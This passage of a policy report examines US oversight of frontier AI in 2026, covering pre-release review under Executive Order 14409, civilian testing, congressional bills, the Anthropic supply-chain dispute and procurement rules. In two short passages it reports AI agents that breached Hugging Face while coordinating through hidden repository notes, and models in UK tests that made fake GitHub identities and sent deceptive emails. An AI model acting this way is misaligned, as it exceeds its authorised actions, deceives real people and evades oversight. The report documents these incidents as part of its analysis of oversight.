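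Khawam and Schnabel also cite the Global AI Talent Tracker from the think tank MacroPolo. According to the tracker, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. These figures suggest that rules aimed at Chinese nationals could affect many people already working at American institutions, although a Chinese degree is not the same as Chinese citizenship.

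There is much less evidence about what researchers have done since June 2026. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere. The same article relays warnings that researchers might move to Europe. Nobody appears to have published a count of people who left or refused American jobs because of the order. The order cannot have caused the steep fall in arrivals that Stanford HAI reported, because the fall came first.

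### Nationality or conduct

The best argument for nationality rules is that a foreign government may have power over its citizens however they behave. Clearance officials have the same worry about applicants' relatives abroad. An employer can also check a passport in minutes, whereas a review of someone's contacts takes longer and can miss what the person has hidden. When a single copy of the weights could give a rival the whole model, a government might reasonably prefer a crude nationality rule to individual reviews that sometimes fail.

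But citizenship is a poor measure of that pressure. A naturalised American may have parents in Shanghai too, but a deemed-export rule would not cover her. It would treat a Canadian with no ties to China as a foreign person who might need a licence. Even ITAR does not always rely on nationality alone. For certain transfers, it lets organisations screen employees for substantive contacts with countries of concern, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.

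The June order is weak evidence that officials thought nationality was the right test. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that they wanted to deal with a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Sacks's account, in which officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model for everyone, supports this. However, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models and dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

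Khawam and Schnabel make a good case for judging most employees by their contacts and conduct, because relatively few people have the most dangerous access and a company can examine them closely. Their approach would work best with intelligence that only the government has. But if officials used that intelligence to advise against nearly every Chinese applicant, without ever giving reasons, the result would be much the same as a nationality rule and harder for applicants to prove.

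## Who reviews frontier models before release

Customers were already using the two models when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 to let officials examine such models earlier, while developers could still change them. It left most of the details to a framework that the government has kept private. Members of Congress have since proposed putting a civilian regulator in charge, and one of their bills would make the regulator's approval compulsory.

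### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review process. They had to consult several other offices, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's civilian AI testers.

The agencies first had to build the classified benchmark for hacking ability, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Whether a model reaches that threshold also depends on how testers run the tasks. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and the threshold is 120. A model might solve 110 of them with one attempt at each, and 135 with ten attempts and better software tools. A developer that doesn't know the test conditions can't reliably predict the result. Ropes & Gray, a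 law firm, says the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually would when a federal agency sets a standard.

The NSA director decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Nobody from the Commerce Department is on that list. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would fall outside the order's definition.

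A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described this as access before public release. In the order as printed in the Federal Register, however, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", and there is no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

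Taking part in a review has drawbacks besides delay. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies may face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that collecting such details in federal systems could attract hackers.

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that defenders have a head start. A power company in the group can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers get the same tool, while one outside the group gets the model at the same time as the attackers. The order separately tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models "where appropriate", but it does not promise any of them a place among the partners. Ropes & Gray warns that this may create a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models first.

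Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. Under a less noticed clause at the end of the order, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials exceeded the 30-day limit, a developer could therefore withdraw from the process but could not use the order to sue them for the delay.

An earlier draft, which the White House pulled on 21 May, allowed 90 days for review, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. The site describes the review as mandatory, but Frazier and Rozenshtein found that the draft claimed no mandatory authority over the industry. A company three months ahead of its competitors could lose its whole lead during a 90-day review, but only a third of it during a 30-day one. A voluntary process therefore puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors decline to join.

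### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Semafor, even those companies had not seen the details of the final version before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also took part in the discussions. The order does not classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that the government had no obligation to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

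Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One of her sources said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This description is broader than the order's, because a national security risk could include help with biological weapons, but also narrower, because the framework exempts open-weight models.

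Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early versions saved during training. Testers then examine a model close to the one the public will use, and their findings are less likely to be out of date at launch. But late testing leaves little time to fix serious problems, and a company that has already planned its launch has more to lose from a delay.

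During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail. The company's employees would have limited access. Nolan infers that a developer might be unable to use its model freely while officials evaluate it. For a company whose engineers write code with their newest model, this restriction could be more harmful than a month's delay in selling it.

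The restriction would also come late. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and dangerous behaviour can begin then. Nolan describes a presentation in which OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to autonomous agents involved in testing an unreleased model. The agents struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, where they eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review that began only when the model was ready for launch would have missed the incident.

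The government has not publicly named the trusted partners, so any count of the organisations with early access would be a guess. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

### Government reviews since June

The government was already influencing releases while its agencies wrote the framework. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners. It had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

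The Center for American Progress, which assembled these statements, concludes that government approval had become standard practice. One case is weak evidence for that. OpenAI also described what it received as a request, though it agreed two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Semafor expected the August framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

On 29 September, after a White House summit, technology executives signed an accord with a separate set of promises about how companies run their own safety work (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

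The accord had no deadlines until December, when the Force agreed them with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
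- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The deadlines also do not require a company to show the government any particular model, but they give a second intelligence official, alongside the NSA director, a role in overseeing frontier developers.

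Because the framework is private, outsiders have little basis for judging how officials used it during the autumn. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described the administration's approach as effectively requiring approval before release.

### The civilian testing centre

The Commerce Department had been testing models for years before the NSA got its new role. Its AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the agreements under revised terms.

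On 5 May 2026, the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes assessments of models after release, so readers cannot tell from it how many the centre examined beforehand. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

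Developers often give the centre versions with weakened safeguards or none at all. If a model refuses to write an attack, testers learn little about whether it could write one, and a thief or a clever user might later get around the refusals. Testing these versions can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, so it needs careful containment. In July, during cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards.

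CAISI seemed to be growing in importance when it signed the May agreements. It was the industry's main contact in government and brought together testers from other agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the centre had to take down its announcement soon after publishing it, while the White House worked out the executive order. The order then gave the centre no role by name. Commerce could advise on the framework through NIST, but the NSA made the final decision on which models were covered.

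In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the White House, Trump ordered the government on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is presumably why the name changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

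CAISSI therefore examines more subjects than the NSA's benchmark does, but its findings do not decide whether a model is covered. If it finds that a model gives dangerous help with biology, it can try to persuade the developer to fix the problem. If the developer refuses, CAISSI has no power under its voluntary agreements to stop the release.

The centre's position is also insecure because Congress has not written the centre into law. An administration can therefore rename it or give its work to another agency without asking Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June discussion draft that would have established the centre by statute, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

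### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. This would move the main decisions from the NSA to a civilian department, as Trahan wants, but would also create the kind of formal barrier to release that Thierer opposes.

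| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What brings a review | Developing advanced models; the July version increased duties with the developer's size | Planning to release an advanced model | Planning to use a model internally or release it |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
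| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency halts |

MONITOR would set up a full licensing system. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Suppose a regulator is short of staff and can complete only ten reviews in a year when developers finish 14 models. If it had only a power to block releases, developers could release the other four without review unless it stepped in, whereas under a licensing system they would have to wait for approval.

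The SAFE draft would regulate more of a company's work. Evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could deploy it, which would help with internal risks that the present framework addresses late. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

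The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait, given how fast AI is advancing.

FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on private testers, who may not be ready either. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors' methods are developing more slowly than the models. Khan raised a similar problem with OpenAI's blueprint, which assumed a new industry of private assessors. She suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Six large companies have promised to hire an auditor by the Super Intelligence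 Force's deadline at the end of the year, which will give an early indication of how many capable auditors exist.

The December proposals, unlike earlier ones, would not override stronger state laws, so a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still have to meet a tougher state rule. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

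The three bills' prospects are uncertain. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version of FRONTIER, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of them.

### One model under two systems

In a hypothetical case, an established American developer finishes training a closed model called Heron on day 0. It spends the next 60 days testing the model and adding safeguards. During that time, its engineers use Heron to write code, and CAISSI tests a version without safeguards under a voluntary agreement with the developer.

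Under the present framework, the company submits the nearly finished model, Heron, on day 60. The NSA director finds that it exceeds the classified threshold. Officials use the full 30 days, during which the company's own staff have limited access. On day 90, the trusted partners receive Heron and start looking for flaws in their own software. If the government is satisfied as quickly as it was with GPT-5.6, the company releases Heron to everyone on day 102, 42 days after the model was ready.

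If officials are still worried on day 102 and ask for another month, the company is legally free to launch anyway. It will probably wait, because it may hold government contracts, wants its next model to go through smoothly, and remembers Lutnick's letter. It may never receive a written decision, and if it tries to challenge the delay, the government can reply that the company agreed to it.

Under an approval law like MONITOR, the company applies on day 60. If an independent organisation needs 45 days to test Heron and the regulator needs another 30 to decide, the company can launch on day 135, which is 33 days later than under the present framework. If the regulator refuses, the company must keep Heron off the market, but it has a formal decision it can contest. The actual difference would depend on the law's deadlines and the regulator's staff.

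The SAFE draft would also require government evaluators to test Heron before the company's engineers began using it for their everyday work, so the first check would come around day 0. If that test took 30 days, the company would lose a month of Heron's help with its own research, even if the public launch date didn't change.

### How different developers would fare

Heron's developer has an advantage over newcomers because it attended the August briefing, knows which officials to call and has worked with government testers for years. A start-up with 60 employees may not know whether the framework covers its model. The start-up can contact CAISSI, but CAISSI does not make the designation.

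The clearance system adds to the difficulty, because someone at the company must have a clearance to hear the NSA explain a classified result. A large developer with defence contracts can send a cleared employee, but a start-up may not have one. A foreign developer would have another reason to hesitate, since giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could, Ropes & Gray expects, raise security concerns in its home country.

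Under a published approval law, the newcomer could at least read its obligations. Congress could also exempt small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft that led to FRONTIER applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. ArcaMax reported that the duty to publish a safety framework started at $500 million. Without such limits, fixed costs would burden small companies most. A $3 million review would take 5% of the revenue of a company that earned $60 million a year, but 0.03% of the revenue of one that earned $10 billion. The newcomer might also run out of money during a long review. If it had nine months of cash left, a 75-day wait would use more than a quarter of it.

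However, a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with rich investors can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. Exempting it from review because of its low revenue would help competition but might leave a dangerous model unexamined. If the law used a capability test instead, the model would be reviewed, but the start-up would have to pay for the review.

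An open-weight developer can currently release a model soonest. If it finished a model as capable as Heron on the same schedule, it could publish the weights without the government review on day 60, 42 days before Heron's general release. It would lack only the government seal that some customers may come to expect.

An approval law that covered open weights would reverse this advantage. The regulator could approve Heron on the condition that its developer kept a filter in place, and order a better one if users found a way around it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a similar condition would be hard to enforce. The regulator would have only one chance to get the decision right, so it would have reason to demand more evidence before approving an open-weight release.

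American approval would also do little about weights that foreign companies publish abroad. Nolan points out that the present exemption already leaves out the models that most worry Washington, which are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CAISSI can test such models without the developer's cooperation, but usually only once they are public. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the weights had been released.

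## How contracts, national laboratories and computing power create approved institutions

A developer can decline government review and still sell its model to the public, but to sell to federal agencies it has to accept their conditions, which can have much the same effect as a licence. The agencies decide which AI services are secure enough for their networks, set the contract terms and choose which suppliers to exclude. The Energy Department also owns some of the country's largest computers and decides which outsiders may use them.

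### How an AI service gets security authorisation

A facility clearance covers a company, but the service it sells needs a separate security authorisation. For cloud services, the main scheme is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. Assessors check controls such as encryption and access logs, and officials then authorise the service for information of low, moderate or high sensitivity. Other agencies can reuse that work. The authorisation covers the security of the service, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

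The Pentagon adds its own scale of "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a developer has to install its model inside them or supply it through a company that already operates there.

Anthropic obtained government security approvals for both its model and its facility, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through partners' platforms in March 2025. In June, Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and approval for Defense Department Impact Levels 4 and 5. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

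### Which developers are on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon picked the frontier developers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work on national security uses of AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

By September 2026 the Pentagon was removing Anthropic from its classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said about 90% of Anthropic's classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said troops were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Maven, a military system supplied by the contractor Palantir. Both developers therefore reached these users through an established contractor's system, much as Anthropic had.

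Michael's remarks are less clear about Google's position on classified networks. Google's Gemini model was already on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, when Vincent (2026) reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. But GenAI.mil is for unclassified work.

Approved tools can also be worse than the ones people use at home. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents.

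### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

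On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formal on 3 March under two laws.

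The Pentagon mainly argued that commanders answer to elected leaders, so a supplier should not decide which lawful operations they may carry out. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael added that Anthropic had expected officials to call it for permission if they needed an exception to its limits.

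The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, made a more moderate case. It accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but did not accept that a company may become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, the government may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but a model could combine them for millions of people in a way no team of analysts could. The company told the Pentagon it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation Michael cited. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another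 supplier.

That offer matters because nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose such an offer. A military can reasonably refuse a product if its maker forbids uses the military considers essential. The legal dispute was about whether the Pentagon could also call the maker a security threat.

### What the designation barred

The government's measures differed greatly in reach:

- Trump's order covered every federal agency, including civilian ones with no military work.
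- Hegseth's announcement prohibited anyone doing business with the military from having "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects.
- The formal designations excluded Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor for covered government technology.

Suppose a shipbuilder builds navy vessels and uses Claude to answer customers' emails. Hegseth's announcement would have made it choose between Claude and its navy contracts. In court, however, the Justice Department described a much narrower rule that would let a contractor keep using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation under the older law would not even stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately.

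Many contractors may still prefer to avoid the risk. After a later court ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

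### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because each law sends disputes to a different court. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define "supply-chain risk" differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
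| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. By the time of her ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also pointed out that officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and the day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials were later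 discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives.

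The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over the models the Pentagon uses. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so it had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old models forever.

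If the Pentagon has installed a version of Anthropic's model, Anthropic cannot switch it off during a battle. The next version might refuse more requests, and officials would have to accept it or fall behind. But they can test a new version before installing it, and Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why such tests would be inadequate.

The majority's reasoning could apply to every other frontier developer, since all train models to refuse some requests. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Pentagon was already asking suppliers for compliant models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract records show the department wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

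On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. Further appeals could change either result.

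### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, extended the Pentagon's position to all the national security agencies while both cases were pending. The White House memorandum has three main provisions on buying AI:

- **Several suppliers.** Agencies had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from more than one company.
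- **No off switch.** Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that national security staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Termination.** Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This includes work as a subcontractor.

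The first provision addresses a real weakness. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind. The second provision, read narrowly, is also easy to defend, because a supplier that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a military user as easily as it can suspend a customer who has not paid. A copy on government servers removes that risk.

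The phrase "prevent use of" could also cover a model trained to refuse a task, or a contract that prohibits one. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not specify how many refusals make a pattern, so a supplier cannot tell how far it may negotiate before putting its existing contracts at risk.

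An agency can end a contract in two ways, and the memorandum allows either. Termination for convenience lets the government stop without blaming the supplier, and the government normally pays for work already done. Termination for default means the supplier failed to perform. It can make the supplier liable for extra costs and damage its chances of winning other contracts.

Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year for important national security needs, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that this would let the NSA keep using Claude Mythos. The exception makes sense if no other model is as good at finding software flaws, but it also gives the most capable developers more bargaining power than a start-up would have.

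Civil liberties groups had a different objection. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's assurances about rights "lip service". If suppliers cannot set their own limits, protection of those rights depends on the law and the officials who interpret it.

NSPM-11 could therefore increase the number of AI companies that supply the security agencies while making their terms more alike. Having five suppliers would protect the Pentagon if one company's technology failed, but if all five had to accept the same clause, they would not offer a range of views on what AI should do in war.

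### The Energy Department's laboratories and computers

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories give developers another route into government work. They have supercomputers, nuclear expertise and large scientific datasets that no AI company can easily reproduce.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect these resources in a single platform for AI research. A materials scientist might train a model on laboratory data, use it to propose new alloys and have robotic equipment test them. Trump's order requires vetting of outside users and collaborators, and compliance with classification and export rules. NSPM-11 later directed the department to use the programme for national security work too, including through partnerships with companies.

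In December 2025 the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such agreements give a company access to scientists and difficult problems, but little protection if it falls out of favour with the government. After Trump's order against Anthropic, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. It also sent the company stop-work orders, according to the San Francisco court.

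The government also wants more secure sites for running large models. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres that private companies would build. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to plan computing facilities that meet "high security requirements" and a range for testing national security uses of AI. The memorandum does not specify the facilities' locations or size, and the test range depends on money from Congress.

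Outsiders can already compete for time on some of the laboratories' unclassified supercomputers. The largest programme, INCITE, covers machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Each year, experts judge proposals from universities, companies and other research organisations. Successful applicants pay nothing if they intend to publish their results, but companies that want to keep their findings private generally have to pay.

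This system is much more open than a classified contract, but it favours scientific projects. A start-up with a good plan for simulating batteries could win computing time, but one that wanted the whole machine for six months to train a commercial language model almost certainly could not.

### Public computing for academics

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, provides computing power to researchers and teachers who cannot afford enough of their own. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies, which contribute computing time, models and data. Applicants in the United States describe what they want to study and how much computing they need. They do not need a clearance. The pilot had supported several hundred projects by late 2025.

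A university group can use the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) to test a model or adapt an existing one, but NAIRR is far too small for training a public rival to the frontier developers' models. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, less than 40% of the estimated cost of xAI's Colossus. The pilot has operated on much less.

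Academics and small companies therefore depend heavily on models that others have trained and published. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which has become a problem for anyone who uses them and wants federal work.

### The proposed bar on Chinese models

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A month later that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. The report recommends barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The recommendation comes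 from the committees' Republican chairmen and has no legal force.

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to have it removed. The report also warns that the models may have security weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

The companies examined had practical reasons for using Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk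 of sending users' data to China, but this does not rule out hidden flaws in the models.

The effect on start-ups would depend on how Congress or the agencies worded the bar. Suppose a company with 12 employees has adapted Qwen to search engineering reports, and a defence contractor offers it a $1 million subcontract. There are at least three possible rules:

- The start-up may not use a Chinese model in the product it delivers.
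- It may not use one for any part of the contract, including the software that helps its engineers write code.
- It may not use one anywhere in its business.

Even the first rule could be expensive. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months. If the start-up also needed six months and assigned three engineers at $200,000 a year each, the change would cost $300,000, or 30% of the contract.

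The second rule would be harder to obey, because a company may not know which models are inside the tools it buys. Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, is one of the companies in the report. Officials would also have to decide whether the ban covered an American model made by further training a Chinese one. If it did, the start-up would need a reliable record of where every model came from.

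A ban is easiest to justify for models that write code for government systems or control equipment, where a hidden flaw could do serious damage. It makes less sense for a model that sorts public documents on an isolated server. The committees themselves found that no American open-weight model matched the price and performance that businesses wanted, and urged a national effort to build one. If the ban took effect before such a model existed, many start-ups would have to buy access to closed models from a few large American developers. They might then be forced to switch again, as a start-up that had built its government product on Claude would have been in March 2026.

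## Limits on research and publication

On 6 December 2026, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering strict rules for AI companies' research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. Most encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If an AI model finds a shortcut, anyone who has that shortcut may be able to read protected data. The rules would restrict what researchers may investigate, even if they have no government contract and have never seen a classified document.

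### The proposals and the pauses

Two anonymous sources described three proposals, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters report:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.
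- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

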